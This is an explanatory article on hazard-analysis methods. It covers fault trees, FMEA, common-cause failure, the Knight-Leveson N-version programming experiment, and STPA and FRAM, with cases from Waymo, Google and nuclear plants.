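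California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere and issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

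Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101. Even if both statements are true, they do not answer the DMV. A car driving at speed in a work zone is a hazard even if no worker is in its way, but if nobody is hurt, the incident does not appear in a record of injury crashes.

The sample size here is the number of closures the cars meet, not the number of miles they drive. To show with 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closures they meet, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an entry. Its July filing gives the number of entries but not the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so readers can't calculate the rate from it.

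The seven cars in May ran similar software in the same region on the same day, so they should be counted as closer to one failed trial than to seven. For the same reason, a fleet can be more dangerous than its average suggests. When a bad combination appears on a busy road, one car after another may make the same mistake.

Changing the software also restarts the count of failure-free operation. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures afterwards can show that it has not. Waymo's freeway service ran for about 19 weeks after the June repair before the cars entered another closure.

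This evidence does not show that the ban saves lives overall. If the cars are also much safer than human drivers on freeways, keeping them off may cause more injuries than it prevents. The 82% does not show whether they are, because it is an average over all the roads they use. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. A few thousand well-chosen encounters with cones, closed ramps and police vehicles could provide that proof, but another 100 million miles of ordinary driving would do little to help.

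## How do fault trees find the sets of conditions that cause an accident?

Fault tree analysis is a way to find dangerous combinations of conditions on paper. The analyst starts with the accident and works backwards, asking at each step what must go wrong for it to happen. Testers can then stage each combination a few thousand times. Engineers at Bell Labs introduced the method around 1960 to study a ballistic missile, according to Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault Tree Analysis*.

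NASA was slow to adopt fault tree analysis. An early calculation had given an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from calculating such probabilities, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). It relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### Following one failure forwards

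Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's parts. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) describes the usual steps. The analyst lists each part's function and the ways the part could fail to perform it, such as a bearing cracking. The analyst then works out each failure mode's causes and its effects, both locally and on the whole system. Finally, the analyst scores each failure mode for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, which ranks the failures.

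Suppose a pump fills a tank through an inlet valve that closes when the tank is full. If the valve sticks open, a level sensor signals a controller, which stops the pump. If that fails, a separate alarm with its own float switch sounds, and an operator stops the pump by hand. The probabilities below are invented and apply to a single filling.

| | What goes wrong | Probability | Effect if everything else works |
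|---|---|---|---|
| V | Valve sticks open | 0.01 | Controller stops the pump |
| S | Level sensor fails | 0.01 | None, because the valve closes |
| C | Controller fails | 0.001 | None, because the valve closes |
| A | Alarm fails | 0.01 | None, because nobody needs it |
| O | Operator does not respond | 0.1 | None, because there is no alarm |

No row ends in an overflow. An FMEA that follows each failure separately is one-factor-at-a-time testing on paper, and it misses the same combinations. Shefa and Topcu judge the method poorly suited to failures that arise from interactions. Analysts can extend it to pairs of failures, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) lists a "double failure matrix" among the available methods. But all ten pairs of failures in this tank are harmless too.

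FMEA is still good at finding parts whose failure alone causes harm. It also gives the fault tree analyst a list of things that can break.

### Working backwards from the overflow

A fault tree has the accident at the top and basic events, such as a failed sensor, at the bottom. Gates connect them. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while an OR gate needs at least one. A voting gate needs at least a set number, such as two out of three.

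For the tank to overflow, the valve must stick open, the automatic cut-off must fail and the manual cut-off must fail. The automatic cut-off fails if the sensor or the controller does. The manual one fails if the alarm does not sound or the operator does not respond. The whole tree is therefore:

**overflow = V AND (S OR C) AND (A OR O)**

A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the accident. It is minimal if removing any one event leaves a set that is no longer enough. Each minimal cut set is like one of the brackets in Mackie's formula for the house fire. The analyst finds them by expanding the expression:

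1. Replace "S OR C" with its two possibilities. This gives V AND S AND (A OR O), or V AND C AND (A OR O).
2. Replace "A OR O" in the same way, which gives {V, S, A}, {V, S, O}, {V, C, A} and {V, C, O}.
3. Delete any set that contains another set on the list. Here there are none, so all four are minimal.

If the events are independent, the probability of each set is the product of its members' probabilities:

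| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Per 100,000 fillings |
|---|---|---|
| Valve, sensor, alarm | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Valve, sensor, operator | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Valve, controller, alarm | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Valve, controller, operator | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | **1.21** |

The total is very slightly too high, because two of the sets can be complete during the same filling and the sum counts that filling twice. The exact figure is 1.20.

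One set, the stuck valve with a failed sensor and an unresponsive operator, accounts for 83% of the risk. Halving the operator's failure rate would reduce the total risk by 45%, while a perfect controller would reduce it by only 9%. Testers can also use the list to stage four combinations of the five events rather than all 32.

Engineers often use two other methods alongside fault trees. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which is common in chemical plants, a team combines a quantity such as flow with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". Considering "more flow" into the tank would lead the team to the stuck valve. The team skips combinations that make no sense, which *What is System Safety?* notes may include "early flow" in a pipe. An event tree starts with one event, such as the stuck valve, and branches forwards at each safeguard according to whether it works.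 In the tank's event tree, the only branch that ends in an overflow has a probability of 0.01 × 0.011 × 0.11, which is again 1.21 in 100,000.

### When two safeguards share a part

Now suppose the designer saves money by removing the float switch and connecting the alarm to the level sensor. A failed sensor then silences the alarm as well:

**overflow = V AND (S OR C) AND (A OR S OR O)**

Expanding this gives six sets. One contains the sensor twice, so it reduces to {V, S}. Three of the others contain {V, S} plus an unnecessary condition, so the analyst deletes them. The three minimal cut sets that remain are {V, S}, {V, C, A} and {V, C, O}. Their probabilities add up to about 10.1 in 100,000, more than eight times the earlier risk.

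An analyst can easily miss this increase by calculating one gate at a time, adding at each OR gate and multiplying at each AND gate. That method gives 0.01 × 0.011 × 0.12, or 1.3 in 100,000, because it treats the sensor's two appearances in the tree as two separate sensors. The analyst can avoid this mistake by finding the minimal cut sets first.

The priorities for reducing risk also change. Halving the operator's failure rate now reduces the risk by only about half a percent, because an operator who hears no alarm does not know to respond.

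*What is System Safety?* gives a similar example of a pressure tank with two relief vents. A computer opens one and a human operator opens the other, but both rely on the same pressure sensor. If the sensor reads too low, neither vent opens.

### Common-cause failure

A careful analyst can find a shared sensor on the wiring diagram. Other common causes are harder to see because the safeguards share no part. In *Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip*, Chen, Dinh and colleagues (2022) mention separate controllers with the same design and redundant servers on the same floor during an earthquake. They also warn that one fault could disable all 16 identical processors in a logic unit of the protection system for the APR1400, a Korean reactor design.

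The simplest way to include such causes in a calculation is the beta-factor model. It splits each channel's failure probability Q into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every channel at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect each channel independently. For two channels:

**P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²**

Suppose each of two channels fails with probability 0.01 and a tenth of its failures come from common causes. The chance that both fail is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108. If all failures were independent, the chance would be 0.01², or 0.0001, so common causes make a joint failure about 11 times as likely.

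Nearly all of that risk comes from the common causes, which extra channels do not remove. A third channel of the same kind would reduce the probability only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, whereas it would be one in a million if all three channels failed independently. Designers can reduce the risk more by lowering β, for example by putting the channels in different rooms or building them from different equipment.

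Choosing β is hard because analysts estimate it from failure records or by judgement, and the records may not include the cause that matters. Analysts could hardly have used data on pumps and alarms to predict the management decisions that disabled several of Bhopal's safeguards together.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Software makes the problem worse because two copies of a program contain the same bugs, so an input that makes one fail will usually make the other fail too. To avoid this, N-version programming has separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system follows the majority of their outputs. Its advocates assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

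John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. A program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests, and each program got a different 200 so that the tests would not filter out the same bugs from all of them.

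Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. By their estimate, a million such unusual events would correspond to about 20 years of use. Most programs did very well:

- Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.
- The worst failed 9,656 times, slightly less than 1% of the tests.
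- On 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. With these individual failure rates, independence would predict about 126.
- On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The tenfold excess is far too large to be chance. Some pairs of programs were even more closely linked. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, less than one joint failure would be expected.

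The bugs show how this can happen without any contact between the programmers. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. In another task, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision.

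### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA who had championed N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the task was too small and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Avizienis wrote that the results reflected "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". He argued that a more disciplined method would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA project with six programs, researchers had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

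In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were better than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of those experiments, although they conceded that its inputs might have been unusually difficult. They also objected to counting identical faults, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. As far as they could find, the six-program project had never tested whether failures were independent. A NASA group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, did test this, with 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected independence.

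Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence, since their critics offered no statistical test that contradicted it. The critics' complaint about realism is more convincing, because the programs had at most about 1,000 lines and most of the programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application.

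Voting made failures much rarer in this experiment, which is sometimes wrongly cited as proof that N-version programming does not work. A vote among three of the programs failed in about 4 tests out of 100,000 on average, compared with about 70 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed in only 0.1 per 100,000. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that results varied widely around this average, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

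### Why hard inputs make programs fail together

A theory published the year before explains this pattern. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, suppose that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives:

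**P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ**

The first term is the risk under independence. The variance adds to that risk unless every input is equally hard, in which case the variance is zero.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs each cause a tenth of all programs to fail, and the other 99% never cause a failure. A single program fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 input in a million, but they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000. If one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. This happens even if the teams writing the programs are completely isolated from each other.

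Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they tried plausible patterns. In one, each program failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough for a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion, but under their model it took 17. Adding programs can even make a vote less reliable, because if more than half of all programs fail on some input, a larger vote is more likely to get it wrong.

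Writing seventeen versions of a program would once have been very expensive. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have begun to generate many versions from one specification, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But lower cost does not reduce the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, and versions from the same model might well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

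It may be better to have the teams work differently, for example with different programming languages. Littlewood and colleagues describe a later model in which inputs that are hard for one method can be easy for another. In principle, two programs written with different methods could fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Separate teams offer little protection against a bad specification, because they all follow it. For example, three programs written to Mars Polar Lander's incomplete specification could all have shut off the engines. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner partly because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements.

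### Missing events and wrong links

The tank's calculated risk of 1.2 in 100,000 includes only the events in the tree. If the analyst overlooked a second filling pipe that causes an overflow once in 10,000 fillings, the true risk would be about nine times as high.

Vesely and colleagues stress that the analyst must choose both the system's outer boundary and the smallest parts to consider. Someone whose telephone rings too quietly only needs to examine the telephone, but static on the line may come from equipment miles away. The tree omits any cause outside the boundary, and it cannot show interactions inside a part treated as a single event.

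The links in the tree can also be wrong. According to *What is System Safety?*, analysts rely on intuition to decide which faults cause which failures and have no technical way to check. In some well-known cases, analysts concluded that a failure was unlikely to happen even once in the lifetime of the universe, but it then began to happen regularly. AECL also used a fault tree to produce its tiny, unjustified probability for a wrong energy setting on the Therac-25.

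For accident investigations, the same textbook recommends checking each link with a test much like Mackie's, but the test cannot find an event that nobody thought of.

### Order, software and feedback

An ordinary AND gate ignores the order of events, which can determine whether they cause an accident. Suppose a switch starts a backup pump when the main pump fails. If the switch breaks first, the backup never starts, but if it breaks afterwards, the backup is already running and no harm is done. If the switch and the main pump each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month, an ordinary tree gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. But if the two orders are equally likely, only half of those cases are dangerous.

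Dynamic fault trees have gates that account for the order of events and for spare parts. The analyst then looks for dangerous sequences as well as dangerous sets, which makes the calculations much larger. A dynamic tree could represent the Therac-25's eight-second window, but only if the analyst already knew that an edit at the wrong moment was dangerous.

Another reason software fits fault trees poorly is that a program can go wrong in countless ways, while a valve has only a few ways to fail and records show roughly how often each occurs. A program can also do harm while meeting its specification, because a command that is correct in one situation can be dangerous in another. A box labelled "software fails" may therefore leave out the dangerous case.

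Feedback is hard to represent in a fault tree, which by definition contains no loops. At Three Mile Island, the operators responded to their instruments, and their actions changed what the instruments showed next. An analyst can include "operators reduce the cooling water" as an event in the tree, but the tree does not represent the feedback loop that made this action seem right to the operators.

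Nuclear engineers have recently tried combining fault trees with a different method for finding software events. In an approach called HAZCADS, analysts first use STPA, which examines control and feedback, to look for commands that would be unsafe in a particular context. They then add these commands to a fault tree and work out the minimal cut sets to see whether any single event could cause the accident. Idaho National Laboratory extended HAZCADS to systems with several layers of redundancy and called the result RESHA.

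Chen and colleagues applied RESHA to a display system that warns operators of the APR1400 reactor when the core is not getting enough cooling. The accident at the top of their fault tree was reactor damage caused by the operator failing to shut the reactor down. The tree contained 41 random hardware failures, 33 branches for failures that spread from one component to another, and 26 branches for software design faults. They reconstructed the system's design from published documents and assumed that its two redundant halves were identical, so the analysis demonstrates the method and does not assess the real reactor.

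If the halves are identical, the same software fault could disable both. The reactor's designers therefore added a second display system on a different kind of computer platform and, as a last resort, a fully analogue one. This diversity goes further than having another team write the same program. It also doesn't depend on a probability for each of the 26 software branches, which the industry has no agreed way to calculate.

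## How does control-based analysis find accidents in which no part fails?

In 2012, a Tupolev aircraft touched down softly in Moscow, a little later than usual and in a crosswind. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not trip, so the software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft by directing engine thrust forwards. The software blocks them in flight because deploying them then would be dangerous. The pilots expected the reversers to work as they always had and, with little runway left, quickly applied high engine power. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment.

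Leveson and Thomas use this accident as an example of a loss in which no component failed. It required a combination of a soft touchdown, a crosswind, a software rule and a pilot habit, each harmless on most landings. An analyst who builds a fault tree from the ways parts can break has no reason to include any of them.

### Accidents as a control problem

Leveson's control-based model of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person or a program) sends commands, called control actions, to a process and receives feedback about what that process is doing. The controller chooses commands using a process model, its picture of the current state. In Moscow, the software's process model showed the aircraft in the air, while the pilots' showed the reversers deployed. Both models were wrong, but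 each action would have been reasonable if the model behind it had been right.

This view can change the remedy. At the University of Graz in Austria, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted well in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Leveson and Thomas recommend correcting the simulator's software instead of the obvious solution, stronger pedals.

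Managers and regulators are controllers too. Leveson uses the model to explain the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor by warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed, from earlier tests, that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst in the reactor. The catalyst's composition had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests. A reaction began and produced gas. A protective system then closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare, and the trapped gas raised the pressure until the reactor exploded.

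The operators had added heat because the start-up seemed slow, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Shell's managers also lacked feedback, since no procedure alerted them that a change in the catalyst had undermined the original tests. Leveson suggests that a routine check for such changes could have warned them.

### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses STAMP to look for accidents before they happen. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, demonstrates it on the automatic doors of a train. In the current version of the method, the analysis has four steps:

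1. Define the losses and hazards. The losses are injuries to people who fall out of the train, get hit by a closing door or cannot escape in an emergency. The hazards are doors that close on someone, doors that open while the train is moving or away from a platform, and passengers who cannot get out in an emergency.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what can command each part of the system and what feedback they get. The door controller can tell the doors to open, stop opening, close or stop closing. It needs to know whether the train is moving, where it is, whether there is an emergency and whether the doorway is clear.
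3. List the unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about and how a safe command could fail to take effect. For example, the controller might close the doors on a passenger because a sensor has failed, because its signal arrives late or because the designers never included one.

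The hazards in step 1 describe the whole train and leave out causes such as "sensor failure". Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who start from particular causes tend to overlook others. Analysts can also begin before a detailed design exists, and the diagram then shows where a controller lacks feedback it needs.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

| Type | Example for "open the doors" |
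|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The train has stopped in an emergency and the doors stay shut |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The train is moving |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The doors open long after an emergency began |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The doors stop halfway during an emergency stop |

Opening the doors is not dangerous in itself. If a command were always unsafe, engineers would not include it in the design. The danger comes from a combination:

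**command (given or withheld) AND context ⇒ hazard**

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". That is plausible for the types themselves, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives has a time and sometimes a duration. But an analyst may still miss some of the contexts that belong under each type.

### Context tables

Thomas made the search for contexts systematic. The analyst takes variables from the wording of the hazards. For example, if the hazard is doors opening away from a platform, the train's position is a variable. The analyst then lists every combination of the variables' values and decides whether the command would be hazardous in each.

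For the command to open the doors, three variables with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. They fit into five rows, because the position matters only when the train has stopped and there is no emergency:

| Train | Emergency | Position | Is it hazardous to open? | Is it hazardous to open late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Either | Yes | Yes |
| Moving | Yes | Either | Yes, assuming passengers can escape to the next car | Yes, on the same assumption |
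| Stopped | Yes | Either | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Away from platform | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | No | At platform | No | No |

Another table covers the contexts in which the controller does not give the command. It includes a fourth variable, whether someone is in the doorway, and so has 16 contexts.

Comparing the tables can expose conflicts in the design. Suppose there is a fire on a moving train and passengers cannot get into the next car. Opening the doors is hazardous, and so is keeping them shut. Even a perfectly reliable door controller has no safe command to give, so the engineers have to change something else, for example by adding a passage between the cars. An analyst who considered one change at a time would miss this conflict, which appears only when the train is moving during an emergency. If the train is moving and there is no emergency, the doors should stay shut, and if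 there is an emergency and the train has stopped, they should open.

A context table would also have suited the Therac-25 radiation machine. The command to turn on the beam could be given at two beam strengths and with the turntable in three positions (for electrons, for X-rays and for the light used to align the patient), which makes six contexts. An analyst could have marked the dangerous ones without reading the software. They include an X-ray-strength beam with the turntable set for electrons, as at Tyler, and a beam with the turntable set for the light, as at Yakima. A rule that the beam stays off unless the turntable matches it would have covered both bugs. This is easier to see in hindsight, but the variables come from the machine's basic design, which its makers knew when they did their safety analysis in 1983.

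Each on/off variable doubles the size of a table, so ten variables would give every command 1,024 contexts. Analysts keep the tables short by marking variables that do not matter, but this relies on judgement and can hide a dangerous combination. Thomas's second table lists not opening the doors as harmless when the train has stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency, whether or not someone is in the doorway. That seems right if the doors are already shut, but if they are closing on a passenger, letting them close is one of the three hazards and reopening them is another.

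### Google's quota outage of 2021

Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources. To avoid waste, an automatic tool called the quota rightsizer monitors how much of its quota each service uses and lowers quotas that are consistently too generous. In 2021, it cut one by far too much and caused a significant outage. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google's reliability engineers use the case to explain STPA. With some details filled in, the four steps go like this:

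1. The loss is an outage. The hazard is that a critical service has fewer resources than it needs, or soon will have.
2. The control structure has two loops. The rightsizer sends new quotas to the quota system and gets back figures for each service's usage. Above it, Google's staff can stop a planned cut, and the designers had built in a delay of several weeks to give them time to do so.
3. One unsafe control action is that the rightsizer lowers a quota below what the service needs. Another is that the staff do not stop such a cut while it is pending.
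4. For the rightsizer's action, Google considers four kinds of scenario, one for each part of the loop.

| Part of the loop | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Controller | The rightsizer calculates the wrong quota from correct usage figures |
| Feedback | The usage figures are wrong or missing |
| Path of the command | The rightsizer sends a command, but the quota system never receives it |
| Controlled process | The quota system receives the command but behaves incorrectly |

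The fault in 2021 was in the feedback, the usage figures that Google's quota rightsizer relied on. Engineers had paid a lot of attention to the algorithm that adjusts quotas, but they understood these figures less well. The figures came from several data collectors and went through complicated calculations. The figure for one critical service was too low, so the rightsizer, working as designed, planned a large cut to that service's quota.

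The system then delayed the cut for several weeks, as intended, but did not notify anyone that it was pending. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, wrote that control requires a goal, a way to act, a model of the system and a way to observe its state. Google's staff had a goal and a way to act, but could not observe the pending cut.

The delay and the notice work only as a pair:

| | Staff get a notice | Staff get no notice |
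|---|---|---|
| Cut applies at once | Outage, with no time to prevent it | Outage |
| Cut waits for weeks | **Staff can prevent the outage** | Outage, weeks later |

Google had added only the delay, but the two safeguards interact, and neither prevents anything without the other. An engineer who tried them separately might conclude that neither is worth having.

The system was in a hazardous state throughout the delay, and someone could have ended the danger in any of those weeks by cancelling the cut. Even an unreliable check would have helped. If a weekly review had a 50% chance of catching the mistake, the chance of missing it four weeks in a row would have been 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

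The article explains the outage in hindsight, so it does not show that STPA would have predicted it. But an analyst following the method would have had to ask how the usage figures could be wrong and how staff would learn of a pending cut. Either question leads towards the flaw. Google has since analysed other systems and reports that the feedback is often less well understood than the commands.

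Other scenarios involve safeguards that interfere with each other. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) examines what could stop an engineer from returning a faulty service to its previous version. If someone has already applied an emergency fix by hand, the service no longer matches the system's records. The system may then block the return to the old version, because it is designed not to overwrite emergency fixes.

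### A road closure that never appears

Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, describe a flaw that Google found on paper, in the system that puts road closures on Google Maps. An outside supplier sends a complete list of closures, and a program compares each new list with the previous one and sends only the changes to the map. The following sequence would leave a closed road looking open:

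1. The first list contains Interstate 95 and 14th Street. Both appear on the map as closed.
2. The next list adds 25th Street. The program sends a command to close it, but for some reason the closure does not appear on the map.
3. The third list drops Interstate 95. The program compares it with the second list, finds that 25th Street is on both, and sends only the command to reopen the interstate.

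The program never tries to close 25th Street again, because it treats the previous list as an accurate record of the map. Klein and colleagues say that no component failed. That is slightly overstated, since something must have stopped the command in step 2 from taking effect. But losing a single command should cause only a brief error, and the design made the error permanent. In the revised control structure, the program receives the closures that are actually on the map.

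Thomas and colleagues report that this analysis took 26 engineer-hours and found seven critical flaws in a design that Google had already approved. They estimate that finding the flaws during testing or after launch would have taken weeks or months. The result is impressive for so little effort, but no other team spent the same time reviewing the design by a different method.

### FRAM and ordinary variation

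The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel proposed the Functional Resonance Accident Model (FRAM) in 2004 to explain accidents that arise from ordinary variation in how people and machines work, even when no part fails and no command is wrong.

A FRAM analyst divides the system into functions, the tasks that people or machines carry out, and notes each function's inputs, outputs, resources, controls, preconditions and timing. The analyst then asks how much each function normally varies and looks for links through which several variations could build up, which Hollnagel calls resonance. Finally, the analyst proposes ways to dampen or monitor the variations.

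Suppose a hospital laboratory reports blood results between 8.40 and 9.10, and a nurse prepares the day's doses at some time between 9.00 and 9.30. The results usually come first. But if the laboratory reports late in its range and the nurse starts early in hers, she may start before the results arrive and use yesterday's instead. If every time within each range is equally likely and the two times are independent, this happens on 1 morning in 18. It happens more often if a busy day delays the laboratory and also makes the nurse start early. Both are working within their normal hours, so a search for mistakes or breakdowns would find nothing.

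An STPA analyst could also find this case by listing "dose prepared before the result arrives" as a command given too early. FRAM instead starts from how the work actually varies, which suits hospitals and control rooms, where people constantly adjust to one another. It is less suited to software that makes the same error every time. Mars Polar Lander's program, for instance, could shut off the engines too early without any variation in its behavior.

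### Does STPA find more than older methods?

In their 2018 handbook, Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison made by then, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They add that in some cases the analysts did not know about an earlier accident, and only STPA found its cause. The handbook cites workshop presentations for some of this evidence.

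Leveson was more cautious in 2026, writing that very few scientific studies had compared STPA with HAZOP, the method in which a team goes through possible deviations such as "more flow". Many of the published comparisons used very simple systems, and the teams using STPA often had little experience with it.

The comparison she considers the most scientific concerns a system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertilizer plant, which Jamal and colleagues published in 2022:

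| | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before the plant opened | After a hydrogen fire, by a team that did not know about it |
| Team | Experts who knew the system in detail | Less than half the size and less familiar with the system |
| Time allowed | Standard for the industry | Less than half as much |
| Found the causes of the fire | No | Yes |

Both teams included people with more than ten years' experience in their method, and both worked from information available before the plant opened. Both methods identified physical problems such as a blocked valve. The HAZOP team produced 436 recommended actions but missed a requirement to cut off a seal gas supply when one of the reactors shut down. According to Leveson, it also paid too little attention to unsafe logic in the automatic controls, to missing feedback and to conflicting commands from different controllers.

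This is good evidence that STPA can find a real flaw that competent people have overlooked. It is weaker evidence that STPA is the better method, because the test used an accident that the HAZOP had already failed to prevent. If each method found 80% of all flaws, independently of the other, then STPA would find 80% of the flaws that HAZOP missed and HAZOP would find none of them, so two equally good methods would look very unequal. A fairer test would also include flaws that surfaced after an STPA, to see how many of them a HAZOP team could find.

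Much of the other evidence also comes from systems that had already been reviewed. A presentation by Kim on STPA for subsea equipment cites a study of a US missile defence system that had already been through the standard hazard analyses. Two people spent three months on an STPA and found so many flaws that fixing them delayed deployment by six months. At Google Maps, the analysts examined a design that had already passed review. A second team using any method might have found something new, so these cases do not show how much of the benefit came from STPA.

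Analysts who applied STPA to a backup cooling system at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant found all the hazard scenarios they already knew from several other methods. This supports the claim that one STPA can replace several separate analyses, which is more modest than the claim that STPA finds many more hazards.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power industry research group, studied several methods because its members found that the traditional ones worked less well than they wanted for digital controls. Its project manager, Ray Torok, described the work to a committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, 2013). Torok said that starting from individual parts, as failure modes analysis does, wastes effort on failures that don't affect safety. He guessed that starting from the accident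 might cut such an analysis from 1,000 pages to 100.

Fault trees share this advantage with STPA because they also start from the accident. EPRI concluded from its research that no single method could deal with all the hazards of digital systems. This led to HAZCADS, which combines STPA and fault trees.

### How much depends on the analyst?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigated whether its staff could use STPA. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes seminars and workshops attended by 59 staff members. The participants learned the concepts and found real flaws in digital controls that teams using traditional methods had overlooked.

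But they also worried that the quality of an STPA depends on who does it. The NRC had no criteria for deciding whether an analyst was competent, and its staff did not yet understand what makes one analysis better than another. They were particularly concerned that a company might seek a licence for a safety system without a diverse backup, on the grounds that STPA had identified all the significant hazards.

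The staff were right to worry about this. Even if STPA finds more hazards than any other method, it may miss some, and a backup of a different design can protect against hazards nobody thought of. The best use of STPA is to decide which protections a system needs, and its results are a poor reason to remove one.

Supporters reply that a small team with varied backgrounds can get consistent results if an experienced facilitator guides it. Full training takes about 80 hours, and the NRC sessions were only an introduction. Older methods depend on judgement too. Thomas reproduces a fault tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The analysts who drew it left out the obvious possibility that the air traffic controller does not notice a warning. STPA at least gives the analyst a diagram to work through and a fixed set of questions about each command.

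### Long lists and missing probabilities

An STPA can find hundreds of scenarios, as Google's analyses have. It does not estimate how likely each one is, because it assumes the worst case throughout. Analysts can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, so that a possible death comes before a possible delay. Klein and colleagues also plot each proposed fix by its effort and impact to identify quick improvements. Neither technique estimates how often a scenario will happen.

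Thomas thinks it is misguided to demand probabilities for software and design errors. In his view, engineers need better ways to find such flaws, and estimating the probability of the ones they already know about doesn't help them do that. This is convincing when the fix is easy. Once Google's engineers knew that nobody would hear about a pending quota cut, they had no reason to calculate the odds before adding a notice.

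It is less convincing when a fix is expensive or when the scenario involves physical parts with known failure rates. For the overflowing tank in the previous section, the fault tree showed that a more reliable operator would reduce the risk far more than a perfect controller would. An STPA of the same tank would list both problems but not show which to spend money on. So it makes sense to use STPA to find scenarios and a fault tree to compare those with believable numbers.

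### Who did the comparisons?

Many of the evaluations come from people with a stake in the method. Leveson created STAMP and STPA. John Thomas wrote the handbook with her, led the NRC study and gave the workshop with Google's engineers. He attended the 2013 committee meeting as part of EPRI's team, and he appears to be a co-author of the fertilizer study.

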